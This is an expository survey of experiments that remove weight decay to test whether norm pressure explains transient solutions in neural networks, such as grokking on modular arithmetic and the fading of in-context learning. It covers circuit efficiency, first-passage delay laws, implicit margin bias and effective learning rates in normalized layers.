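# Removing weight decay to test norm-pressure explanations of transient neural network solutions

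## Transient solutions and the weight-decay removal test

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples, called the training loss. For most tasks, many different weight settings reach about the same low loss, but they can produce answers by different methods. One may work as a lookup table for the training examples, while another computes each answer from a rule. Over a long training run, a network can move from one method to another, and sometimes it loses a method that already worked.

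A transient solution is a way of solving the task that a network learns during training and later loses or stops using. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, call such cases "transient structure" and list examples from arithmetic, language modeling and the prediction of Markov sequences. A common explanation for why training undoes a working solution is that the later solution may work with smaller weights. Training often includes weight decay, which favors small weights, so if this explanation is right, removing weight decay should preserve the earlier solution. The experiment takes little compute on a small network, and researchers have run it many times, with conflicting results.

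### Two cases

Grokking is a late jump in test accuracy (accuracy on examples outside the training set) long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*, after training small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. A much-studied version uses modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: with 113 hours on the clock, 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network memorized these sums within about 1,400 steps but did badly on the rest, and it answered nearly all the unseen sums correctly only after some 10,000 steps. The number of steps between fitting the training set and generalizing is the grokking delay.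 Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network used a general rule: it turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and reads the sum off the circle, at five different frequencies. This rule replaced the memorizing solution, meaning weights that fit the training examples without the rule. To track the change, they deleted the rule's frequencies from the network's output at successive points in training and recomputed the loss on the training sums. Early on, the deletion did little harm because the network was relying on memorization. Later, the same deletion raised the loss, so by then the network's performance no longer came from memorization.

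The other case involves two ways of using examples. In-context learning (ICL) means answering from examples in the input, without changing the weights, and in-weights learning (IWL) means answering from input-label pairs stored in the weights during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a task that either one can solve. The network receives eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and must then label a ninth picture. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the network can copy their label. But every character also keeps its label throughout training, so a network that has memorized the labels can ignore the eight pairs. Singh and colleagues therefore tested the network on sequences with the labels replaced by 0 or 1 at random, so that only the context gives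 the answer. Accuracy on these sequences rose and then, over a very long run, fell again while the training loss kept falling.

"Stored labels" slightly simplifies what comes after ICL. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a hybrid strategy in a smaller network, where the network recalls which label belongs to the last picture but succeeds only if that label also appears somewhere in the context. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports the same slow decline of ICL on a toy problem with five classes in three dimensions, so the fading is not peculiar to handwritten characters.

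### Weight norm, L2 regularization and weight decay

The vector θ lists all the weights of a network. The weight norm ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of θ, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and V is the squared norm, ‖θ‖². For example, a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has norm 5 and V = 25.

L2 regularization adds a penalty on V to the loss, so that training minimizes

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

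where L(θ) is the loss on the examples and λ, which is zero or positive, sets the strength of the penalty. The device is older than deep learning. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) traces it to work from 1963 on ill-conditioned least-squares problems, and credits Krogh and Hertz (1991) with formalizing it for neural networks.

Weight decay is more direct: it shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. In the notation of Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, one training step reads

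θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old weights. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so subtracting a little of it lowers the loss. The learning rate η, a small positive number, sets how much to subtract. The factor (1 − ηλ) is slightly below 1, so it shrinks the weights. When λ = 0, the factor is exactly 1 and only the gradient term changes the weights.

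Under plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent. The gradient of (λ/2)‖θ‖² is λθ, so a step down the penalized loss subtracts η(∇L(θ) + λθ) from θ, and collecting the terms in θ gives the update above. But the experiments on grokking and transient ICL mostly use Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the equivalence then fails. Adam also divides the gradient of a penalty placed inside the loss, so the penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less than decay would. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, shrinks all weights at the same rate, separately from this division. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that even momentum, a milder change to gradient descent, breaks the equivalence. Nanda and colleagues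 trained with AdamW, whereas the 2023 study by Singh and colleagues used Adam with an L2 penalty in the loss, so a given value of λ does not have the same effect in both.

Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so weight decay multiplied the weights by 0.999 at each step, before the gradient update. Without a gradient, this would halve the norm in about 690 steps and leave 37% of it after 1,000. V would fall roughly as e^(−2ηλt), where t is the number of steps. Real networks lose norm more slowly. In one-layer transformers trained with AdamW, Truong and colleagues measured V falling at about a quarter of that rate between memorization and generalization.

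### The explanation and the test

When two weight settings fit the training data equally well, the gradient is close to zero at both, and decay is nearly the only thing still moving the weights. For example, if a model with two weights, u and v, outputs u·v·x and the correct answer is x, every pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly. Both (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) do, but the squared norm V is about 100 for the first and 2 for the second. If training starts at (10, 0.1), decay shrinks both weights slightly, and the product drops below 1. The gradient then pushes the product back toward 1, almost entirely by raising v, because with u at 10 and v at 0.1, a small change in v moves the product a hundred times as far as the same change in u. Over many steps, u falls and v rises until the pair is close to (1, 1). With λ at zero, the pair stays at (10, 0.1) indefinitely because the gradient there is exactly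 zero.

The norm-pressure explanation extends this picture from single weights to whole mechanisms: a solution fades because training favors small weights and its successor fits the data with a smaller norm. In Nanda and colleagues' account of the end of grokking, the network no longer needs the memorized answers once the rule on the circle solves the sums with a smaller norm, so weight decay removes them. Their recorded norms fit this account, since the sum of squared weights fell gently while the rule was forming and steeply while the memorized part was disappearing. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports the same direction of change in a larger set of runs. In all 14 runs with a real delay, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization.

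But a falling norm is weak evidence on its own, because weight decay tends to shrink the norm once the network has fitted its data, whatever caused the change of solution. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a split in the literature between researchers who find that grokking happens at a characteristic norm and those who consider the norm a mere correlate. Making progress on this question requires an intervention.

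The removal test consists of training with λ set to zero, from the start or from a chosen step, and checking whether the transient solution persists. Ideally, the run has the same initial weights, data and other settings as a run with λ > 0 in which the solution faded. If weight decay drives the fading, the solution should persist when λ is zero.

Neither outcome is fully conclusive. A solution that persists has been shown to last only as long as the training run. In the opening example of Power and colleagues, division modulo 97, the network took close to a million steps to generalize. They trained for 100,000 steps in most of their experiments, and if they had stopped there in this one, the network would have appeared to have memorized permanently.

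If the solution still fades at λ = 0, decay was not necessary, but norm pressure may still have contributed. Norm pressure can be explicit, from a decay or penalty term, or implicit, from the loss and the optimizer, and the removal test does not eliminate the implicit kind. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) speculates that an implicit effect of this kind accounts for grokking without decay. The cause may also have little to do with norms. Carroll and colleagues studied transformers that at first behave like ridge regression, a standard method that handles any linear relation, and then specialize in the particular relations in their training data. Specializing lowers the training loss, which would favor the switch even without decay.

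Transient ICL is in a sense the opposite of grokking, as Singh and colleagues note. In grokking, the network moves from stored answers to a rule that covers unseen cases. In transient ICL, it moves from a method that can handle new labels to one that depends on labels it has stored. Norm pressure can therefore explain grokking only if memorization has the larger norm, and it can explain the loss of ICL only if storing labels takes less norm than using the context. Because the tasks and networks differ, both conditions could hold, or only one. So if the explanation passes a removal test in one case, that is no evidence that it holds in the other.

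Many networks that grok with weight decay, such as the modular-addition transformers of Nanda and colleagues, stop grokking at λ = 0. Others grok anyway, including the division example that Power and colleagues trained without weight decay. In the best-known case of transient ICL, Singh and colleagues saw ICL emerge and then disappear at λ = 0, and adding a moderate L2 penalty prevented the loss of ICL for as long as they trained.

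## What a norm-pressure explanation has to assume and predict

A norm-pressure explanation assumes that the earlier and later solutions fit the training data about equally well, and that the later one has a smaller norm. It also assumes that something pushes the weights toward smaller norms fast enough to matter within the training run, and that a path of low training loss connects the two solutions. Setting the weight decay coefficient λ to zero affects only the push toward smaller norms, so how to interpret a removal test depends on whether the other assumptions hold in the network being tested.

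### The premises

Take equal fit first. If the later solution fits the training data better, the training loss already favors it and the norm has little left to explain. The transformers of Carroll and colleagues, which lower their loss by specializing, may be a case of this. If the later solution fits worse, the saving in norm has to pay for the difference. Under L2 regularization the switch lowers the penalized loss only if

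(λ/2)(V_early − V_late) > L_late − L_early

where V is the squared norm and L the training loss of each solution. An experimenter would then find a threshold, with a switch above some value of λ and none below it, however long the run. When the two losses are equal, the right-hand side is zero and any positive λ is enough.

Norm separation means that the earlier solution has a larger norm than the later one at comparable training loss. Without it, weight decay favors the earlier solution or neither. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained ten one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. V averaged about 3,700 when the networks had memorized the training data and about 300 after they had generalized. But weight decay was active between the two measurements, so the gap does not show that memorizing requires a larger norm than learning the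 rule at the same training loss.

The same group offers a proof that a grokking delay requires norm separation, in that preprint and again in the later first-passage preprint. The reasoning is that after memorization, decay can only lower V, so the network cannot move from the memorizing solution to one with a larger norm. But the proof assumes that λ is positive and that the loss gradient is too weak to raise the norm. It therefore rules out a switch caused by norm pressure without norm separation, but not a switch with some other cause.

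Truong and colleagues' supporting experiment uses sparse parity, a task in which the label depends on whether three particular bits out of 20 contain an odd number of ones. The norm was higher at the end of training than at memorization, and they saw no grokking delay in any of 15 runs. This agrees with the theorem but gives it little support, because the networks learned the training and test examples at practically the same time, so there was no transient solution whose survival could have depended on the norm.

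In the two-weight model from the previous section, the loss gradient is zero once the fit is exact, so nothing moves the weights without decay. Real classifiers don't reach a zero gradient, because their usual loss keeps falling slightly as the weights grow. Implicit forces, such as gradient descent's bias toward large margins, can therefore still move the weights when decay is removed.

The force also has to be the right strength for the run. If it is too weak, the transient solution is still there when training ends. In the first-passage preprint, Truong and colleagues saw no grokking within 50,000 steps at λ = 0.01. If the force is too strong, the transient solution never forms. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, AdamW memorized the training sums in about 200 steps, but plain gradient descent stayed below 2% training accuracy for 20,000 steps because decay shrank the weights faster than the small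 gradients could build them up.

The last premise is that a low-loss route leads to the solution with the smaller norm. In the two-weight model, decay moves the network from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) along a curve of perfect fits. The pair (−1, −1) fits equally well and also has a squared norm of 2, but the network never gets there because every route to it passes through a point where the product is zero and the fit is bad. Other small-norm solutions can be out of reach for the same reason. For real networks, Truong and colleagues rely on Boursier and colleagues (2025), who proved for an idealized, continuous form of gradient descent that training first reaches a fit and then drifts toward smaller norm along the set of fitting weights.

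To get from memorization to generalization, the weight vector has to change direction as well as shrink. In many networks, shrinking all weights by the same factor rescales all the output scores together and leaves their ranking unchanged, so a memorizing network that only shrinks gives the same answers with less confidence. Truong and colleagues measured the angle between the current weight vector and the weight vector at memorization in 36 runs over 12 settings. When test accuracy reached 50%, the angle averaged 53°, ranging from 44° to 73° across settings. Weight decay by itself shrinks the vector without turning it, so the loss gradient must change its direction. Norm pressure is therefore at most one part of the mechanism. It keeps disturbing the fit, and the gradient restores the fit with a different mix of weights.

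Norm pressure can explain why a network might leave a solution with a large norm, but not why it learned that solution first. The explanation must also assume that the later solution is slower to learn. Otherwise the network would use the later solution from the start, and there would be no transient solution to observe.

### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned these premises into a testable theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They define a circuit as an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the scores that a classifier gives to the possible answers. The classifier picks the answer with the highest logit. A circuit is efficient to the extent that it produces large logits with a small parameter norm.

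The comparison uses logits rather than accuracy because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, can keep falling after the answers are correct. With two possible answers, if the correct one's logit is higher by m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.13 when m is 2 and 0.02 when m is 4. So once every training answer is right, a network can still lower its loss by scaling up its logits, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance. An efficient circuit lowers the loss more for the same increase in norm, so it ends up stronger.

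A small model makes this exact. Let circuit i have strength w_i, and let P_i be the norm it needs to produce logits of a standard size, so that a lower P_i means higher efficiency. Suppose also that multiplying all the weights of a circuit by a factor a multiplies its logits by a^k. A circuit of strength w_i then needs norm w_i^(1/k) P_i, and the penalized loss is

L(w) = L_train(Σ w_i C_i) + (λ/2) Σ (w_i^(1/k) P_i)²

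where C_i stands for the logits of circuit i at standard size. Varma and colleagues prove that if all circuits give the same logits on the training data, the best split depends on k. For k of 2 or more, the most efficient circuit takes everything. For k below 2, every circuit keeps a share proportional to P_i^(−2k/(2−k)). In their simulation, memorization needs twice the norm of the rule and k is 1.2, so the exponent is −3 and the rule ends up eight times as strong as memorization.

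The simulation also includes the difference in learning speed, and it shows what happens without each ingredient. When the rule is learned slowly but needs less norm than memorization, it starts to grow at around step 2,500 and then displaces memorization, producing the late drop in test loss seen in grokking. When the rule needs more norm than memorization, it never grows. When both circuits learn equally fast, test loss falls together with training loss and there is no grokking. Varma and colleagues present the simulation as a check that the ingredients are sufficient for grokking. It cannot show whether a real network has the same ingredients, because both of its circuits are lookup tables with adjustable strength.

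In this model, any positive λ leads to the same split between the circuits. At λ = 0, only the training loss remains. Because the circuits give identical logits on the training data, this loss depends only on the sum of their strengths, so every split is equally good. Removing weight decay therefore eliminates the preference between the solutions, whereas lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 should change only how long the network takes to reach the preferred split.

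Whether the rule is more efficient than memorization depends on the amount of training data. A rule that already covers a new example needs no extra norm for it, while a memorizing circuit has to store almost every new example separately. Varma and colleagues therefore expect memorization to become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the rule's efficiency stays the same. The two are equally efficient at a critical dataset size. Weight decay favors the rule above that size and memorization below it, so grokking should not happen at any λ when the dataset is smaller than the critical size.

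To test the first part, they trained networks that could contain only one of the two circuits. Random labels leave no rule to find, so a network trained on them can only memorize. For the rule, they trained networks on large datasets and used those in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the rule on the circle. To reach a given logit, memorization needed more norm as the dataset grew, while the rule needed the same norm at every size. This is much better evidence for norm separation than a falling norm during training, because it compares the two solutions at a matched output. The results also show limits to the idea, since the random seed made a considerable difference and the most efficient memorizing networks needed less norm than networks that used the rule.

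The theory also predicts that a network can lose the rule again. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums modulo 113 until they generalized, then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking, and the rule is the transient solution in this case. The later data contained nothing new, unlike in the common case where networks forget old skills while training on new data, and accuracy dropped sharply around a particular subset size. The curves for different strengths of decay nearly coincided, as they should if λ affects only the speed. Most of nine other arithmetic and symmetry tasks showed the same pattern.

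Close to the critical size, the theory allows mixtures of the two circuits. At least six of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 sums settled at an intermediate test accuracy. One run on 1,532 sums stayed at about 55% for some ten million passes through the data, then rose to 100% as its norm dropped. The critical size also depends on the weights a network starts from. Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 sums to reach a test accuracy of about 70%, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept of a critical size oversimplified. The starting point would make no difference if only the final balance between loss and norm mattered.

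A removal test on too small a dataset can therefore mislead. Memorization would persist at λ = 0, but it would also persist with weight decay, because it is the lower-norm solution on a dataset that small. Detecting this requires a matching run with decay.

### How long the switch should take

The explanation also predicts how long the transient solution should last. If the loss gradient is negligible after memorization, the squared norm shrinks at the rate given in the previous section:

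V_t ≈ V_mem e^(−2ηλt)

where V_mem is the squared norm at memorization. Now suppose that the switch occurs when V has fallen to a particular value V∗. Setting V_t equal to V∗ and solving for t gives

delay ≈ log(V_mem/V∗) / (2ηλ)

with the natural logarithm. Physicists call the moment at which a moving quantity first reaches a threshold its first-passage time, hence the name first-passage law. It makes the delay inversely proportional to both the learning rate and the decay strength, but only weakly dependent on the distance that the norm has to fall. Squaring the ratio V_mem/V∗ merely doubles the delay.

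With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and a norm ratio of 10, the formula gives 2.30/0.002, or about 1,150 steps. This holds for plain gradient descent. Under AdamW, V falls more slowly because the optimizer rescales even a tiny loss gradient into a step of ordinary length. Truong and colleagues measured this slowdown in one-layer transformers and found that V fell at 0.24 times the formula's rate, the median of straight-line fits to log V in 39 runs. With this correction, the delay in the example becomes about 4,800 steps. At λ = 0.1 it is about 48,000, and at λ = 0 the formula predicts no switch.

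The correction factor is measured rather than derived, and it depends on the network. Truong and colleagues found 0.21 for a network without attention, and 0.37 and 0.175 for two versions of a two-layer transformer that differed in normalization and other details. At the same norm ratio, the delays for those two versions would differ by about a factor of two.

The runs in both of the group's preprints show AdamW shrinking the squared norm V more slowly than decay alone would, but they disagree about how much. The earlier preprint reports the opposite, that V shrinks faster than expected, at 1.41 times the nominal rate. Much of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. Truong and colleagues divided by ηλ in the earlier preprint, but a squared norm under pure decay shrinks at 2ηλ, and dividing by that rate gives about 0.7. They also fitted a curve that levels off at a floor. When the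 later preprint uses a curve of that shape, its factor for a one-layer transformer on the same task rises from 0.30 to 0.55.

The floor may also determine whether the switch happens at all. The first-passage preprint, citing Kosson and colleagues (2024), gives the floor for a single vector of C weights under AdamW as roughly ηC/(2λ), so it rises as λ falls. For all 220,000 weights of the one-layer transformer, the formula gives a floor of 110 at λ = 1 and 11,000 at λ = 0.01. The second figure is close to the norm at memorization, about 11,800, and far above the threshold of about 2,500. This calculation crudely treats the whole network as one vector moved by random steps, so it suggests only that very weak decay under AdamW may prevent the switch rather than postpone it. The first-passage law predicts only a delay, of roughly 300,000 steps at λ = 0.01. The 50,000-step run that did not grok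 is consistent with either prevention or delay.

The derivation also has a gap. If the gradient were zero throughout, the weight vector would shrink without changing direction, and the rule would never appear. The law calculates the delay from how fast the norm falls, but the norm at which the switch occurs has to be taken from experiment. The law also assumes that the switch is delayed because the norm must fall first. The run on 1,532 sums, which spent ten million passes on a plateau, suggests otherwise near the critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues usually trained with λ = 1 and η = 0.001, and at these settings the law gives delays of thousands of steps.

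### How well the law predicts held-out runs

Truong and colleagues calibrated the law on ten runs, all with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and modulus 97. These runs gave a correction factor of 0.252 and a threshold V∗ of 2,501, the median squared norm at which test accuracy first reached 50%. They then predicted the delays of other runs from these two constants, the known η and λ, and each run's norm at memorization.

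The prediction was off by 17.7% on average across 26 runs of the one-layer transformer with other learning rates and decay strengths, whose delays spanned a 41-fold range. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by about 20% at the calibration setting, so there was little room for improvement. Adding eight runs of the network without attention gave an error of 18.0% over 34 runs. This is only a limited test of transfer between architectures, because four of the ten calibration runs also used a network without attention. Including other moduli raised the error to 23.3% over 46 runs. Most of the increase came from small moduli, with an error of 46% at modulus 67 and 70% at modulus 53.

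The accuracy over a 41-fold range is strong evidence that decay sets the pace of grokking in these networks, but weaker evidence about the role of the norm. In the nine settings behind the 26 runs, the median time to grok ranged from 1,400 to 45,550 steps, but each median multiplied by ηλ fell between 2.8 and 4.9. A rule that ignored the norm and made the delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) would therefore capture most of the range. So would any mechanism in which decay sets the timescale, whether or not the norm triggers the switch.

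The law depends on the norm through the ratio V_mem/V∗, and the evidence for this dependence is mixed. The earlier preprint reports a correlation of 0.91 between the delay and the logarithm of a similar ratio, which uses the norm after grokking instead of V∗. In the later one, a simple regression on that logarithm explained only about 8% of the variation. The threshold also varied, from about 1,200 at modulus 53 to about 3,300 at modulus 113 for the one-layer transformer. As a share of the norm at memorization it was steadier, averaging 0.195, which suggests that a relative threshold would work better than the fixed one.

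Both papers are preprints by the same four authors, from a small research company and a banking academy in Hanoi. The predictions cover small networks trained on modular arithmetic, all with positive λ, so the law is an extrapolation at λ = 0.

### Possible outcomes of a removal test

A run without weight decay (λ = 0) can have four outcomes relative to its matching run, in which the transient solution faded under decay.

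| At λ = 0, the transient solution | Explicit norm pressure | Implicit norm pressure | Causes other than the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| persists to the end of the run | Passes the test, but remains unproven | Absent, or too weak to act within the run | Absent, too slow, or themselves dependent on decay |
| fades later than with decay | Not necessary, but may speed up the fading | Can account for the fading that remains | Can account for the fading that remains |
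| fades on schedule | Not necessary, and no visible contribution | Possible only if it far outweighs the explicit pressure | The likelier cause |
| fades sooner, or fades only without decay | Refuted, since decay helps to preserve the solution | Possible only if it favors a different solution than decay does | The likelier cause, acting against decay |

The explicit version of the explanation requires the transient solution to persist when λ is zero, so a solution that still fades refutes it. Persistence does not prove the explanation, however long the run, because weight decay affects more than the choice between a large-norm and a small-norm solution, and removing it also stops any other process that needs it.

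Fading at λ = 0 refutes only the explicit version. Varma and colleagues concede that such cases leave their account incomplete. The implicit force that they propose would act together with decay, and the speed of the switch would depend on the sum of the two. In terms of the first-passage law, this would add a constant r to the rate:

delay ≈ log(V_mem/V∗) / (2cηλ + r)

where c is the correction factor for the optimizer. At λ = 0 the delay is then long but finite. The formula is only a rough translation, since without decay the norm need not fall at all, and an implicit force would have to work through the direction of the weights. It also makes the theory harder to refute. A force that nobody has measured separately can account for almost any delay at λ = 0, so a defender of the implicit version has to state in advance how strong the force is, or which other intervention would remove it.

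Runs at several positive values of λ can help test whether decay is the only force. If it is, halving λ should double the delay, and a second force would make the increase smaller. In the first-passage preprint, the median time to grok rose from 23,900 steps at λ = 0.194 to 45,550 at λ = 0.097, a factor of 1.9. Any second force is therefore probably small at these strengths, although the medians come from only three runs and two runs. Repeated runs are also needed to tell whether a solution fades later or on schedule, since 20% variation between seeds can easily hide a small effect of decay.

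The bottom row of the table matters most for in-context learning (ICL). A solution that fades only when weight decay is off probably has a smaller norm than its successor, although decay could also preserve it by hindering the successor in some other way. Varma and colleagues interpret Singh and colleagues' results on transient ICL in terms of the norm. They suggest that ICL is a general method, that with enough training data it is more efficient than stored labels, and that weight decay therefore protects it. If they are right, norm pressure exists in those networks but works against the loss of ICL, so something else must cause that loss.

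## What else changes when weight decay is turned off

Setting λ to zero leaves implicit norm pressure in place. It also affects how fast the weights change direction, how noisy the updates are and whether the run stays stable. Any of these side effects can make a transient solution survive or disappear for reasons unrelated to its norm, so a removal test needs further runs to detect them.

### Implicit pressure toward large margins

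Under cross-entropy loss, a network's weights keep growing after it has fitted its data unless weight decay limits their growth. The direction of this growth determines which solution the network ends up with.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor c multiplies the outputs by c^k. Fully connected networks with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and output zero otherwise) behave this way if they have no bias terms, and k is then the number of layers. The margin q_n of training example n is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any other answer. Dividing the smallest margin by ‖θ‖^k gives the normalized margin, which depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Lyu and Li proved that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed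 version of the normalized margin never decreases. They also proved that any direction in which the weights settle meets the first-order conditions for a solution of this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to q_n(θ) ≥ 1 for every training example n

The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. If k is 2, a solution with a normalized margin of 0.01 needs a norm of 10 to reach a margin of 1, while one with a normalized margin of 0.04 needs a norm of only 5. Gradient descent on cross-entropy therefore has a bias toward solutions that need little norm for their margin, similar to the one that the norm-pressure explanation attributes to weight decay. But the norm still grows without limit during training, so a rising norm at λ = 0 is not evidence that norm pressure is absent.

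Suppose the output of the two-weight model is again u·v·x, but the task is now to classify the single example x = 1 as positive, with loss log(1 + e^(−uv)). Each small step of gradient descent raises u² and v² by the same amount, so their difference stays constant while both grow. Starting from (10, 0.1), the weights therefore approach equal size, as they would under decay, but by growing. With η = 0.001, the ratio u/v takes about 200,000 steps to fall from 100 to 10, and more than 10²⁹ steps to reach 2. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 brings the ratio to 2 in about 17,000 steps. The starting point is deliberately lopsided, and a real network can move in many other directions, but the example shows that an implicit pressure can exist and still be far too weak to matter within a run.

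In Lyu and Li's general result, the norm similarly grows as (log T)^(1/k), where T is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For a two-layer network, going from T = 10,000 to T = 100,000 raises (log T)^(1/k) by only 12%. When they trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate, but reached about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. Adam should speed up the drift in a similar way, because its steps stay about the usual size even when the gradients are tiny. The logarithmic rate may therefore understate the implicit pressure in the Adam runs that make up most of the removal literature. Rounding errors can instead stop learning altogether, a failure known as softmax collapse.

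Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved for a similar class of networks that the direction of the weights converges, so the network's predictions eventually settle. The final predictions need not have the largest possible margin. Several solutions can satisfy the first-order conditions, and if a memorizing solution is one of them, the drift may never leave it. Neither theorem covers bias terms or the skip connections found in transformers, although Ji and Telgarsky's experiments found that margins settled in much the same way in a standard DenseNet, which has both.

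Under squared error, this drift stops once the fit is exact. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an example in the original version of its two-weight model, which outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. Within about ten steps, the weights are near (0, 2), which fits that sum but gets most others wrong. Weight decay then moves them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. This takes a few hundred steps, and longer for smaller λ. At λ = 0, the weights would stay near (0, 2).

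Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that when λ is very small, this decay-driven movement begins after a time of order 1/λ. The proof requires the training path without decay to stay bounded, so it does not cover classifiers that fit their data perfectly, whose weights grow forever. Boursier and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, grokking without decay happens in classification but cannot happen in regression.

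An experimenter can test for implicit margin pressure by repeating the λ = 0 run with squared error instead of cross-entropy. If the transient solution fades under cross-entropy but persists under squared error, margin pressure is a likely cause. But changing the loss also changes what the network learns early on, so the experimenter needs a second squared-error run, with weight decay, to confirm that the same solution forms and fades under that loss.

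### Learning speed in normalized layers

Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. If the weights w feed directly into such a layer, multiplying them by any positive factor α leaves the output unchanged, so L(αw) = L(w). These weights can compute the same thing at norm 1 as at norm 10, so decaying them cannot favor one solution over another by its norm. The decay mainly affects the learning rate. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, credit this observation to van Laarhoven (2017).

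The effective learning rate follows in a few steps. Differentiating L(αw) = L(w) with respect to w gives α∇L(αw) = ∇L(w), so the gradient is half as large when the norm is twice as large. If g is the size of the gradient at norm 1, its size at norm ‖w‖ is g/‖w‖, and one step of plain gradient descent has length ηg/‖w‖. The gradient is also at right angles to w, because the loss does not change along w. A short step at right angles turns the vector by roughly its own length divided by ‖w‖, in radians:

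angle per step ≈ ηg/‖w‖²

Since only the direction of w affects the output, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖². Doubling the norm halves the length of the step and also halves the angle that a step of given length produces, so it cuts the effective rate to a quarter. Under Adam, the length of a step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so the effective rate is η/‖w‖ and doubling the norm only halves it.

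Without decay, every step at right angles to w makes w slightly longer, as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either of the other sides. The effective learning rate falls as the norm grows, so removing decay from normalized layers is like adding a schedule that gradually lowers the learning rate. A transient solution may therefore survive at λ = 0 because the network has almost stopped changing.

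With decay, the two effects balance. Decay lowers ‖w‖² by about 2ηλ‖w‖² at each step, and the gradient step adds (ηg/‖w‖)². These are equal when ‖w‖⁴ = ηg²/(2λ), and putting this norm into the formula for the angle gives

angle per step = √(2ηλ)

In this steady state, which Kosson and colleagues call rotational equilibrium, the angle the weights turn per step does not depend on the size of the gradient. They derived it by treating training as a random walk dominated by noise, and found that the predicted angles matched normalized layers in an image classifier and a language model. For AdamW, the angle is √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and β₁ sets the amount of momentum and is usually 0.9. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the weights of a normalized layer turn by about 0.6 degrees per step. Halving λ lowers this by about 30%, so even two runs with different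 positive values of λ learn at different speeds.

Kosson and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of decay comes from this effect, using an optimizer that holds the norms fixed and turns the weights by the equilibrium angle on average. A small image classifier reached 92.2% accuracy with AdamW, 91.1% at λ = 0, and 92.4% with the fixed-norm optimizer. A translation model was an exception, with decay so weak that training never came near equilibrium and removing the decay made no difference. Imposing the equilibrium angle on this model cut its translation score from 34.6 to 20.0, but retuning restored it.

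D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, 2024) ran a similar control on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights whose output is not strictly independent of weight scale. They trained it without decay but raised the learning rate as the norm grew, so that η/‖w‖ followed the same curve as in a run with λ = 0.1 or 0.3. At full numerical precision, the training loss matched that of the decayed run throughout. When they instead matched η/‖w‖², the formula for plain gradient descent, the runs diverged early. These experiments show that a difference between runs with and without decay can come entirely from the effective learning rate. They do not show that learning speed explains any particular case of fading, because neither tracked which of two solutions the network was using.

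The learning-rate schedule can also make the norm fall late in training. Under AdamW, the equilibrium norm is proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, so the norm falls when the schedule lowers η and λ stays the same. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* reports steadier weight and gradient norms when λ is lowered in proportion to η, which keeps the ratio constant. Without this correction, an experimenter could mistake the schedule's effect for the network moving to a solution with a smaller norm.

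To control for learning speed, the experimenter adds a λ = 0 run that matches the effective learning rate of the decayed run. This requires recording the norm of each normalized layer in the decayed run, then raising that layer's learning rate in the λ = 0 run so that η/‖w‖² (or η/‖w‖ under Adam) follows the same curve in both. Raising the rate for the whole network would also speed up biases and unnormalized layers. If the transient solution persists in the ordinary λ = 0 run but fades in the matched one, weight decay made it fade through its effect on learning speed.

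### L2 penalties and decoupled decay under Adam

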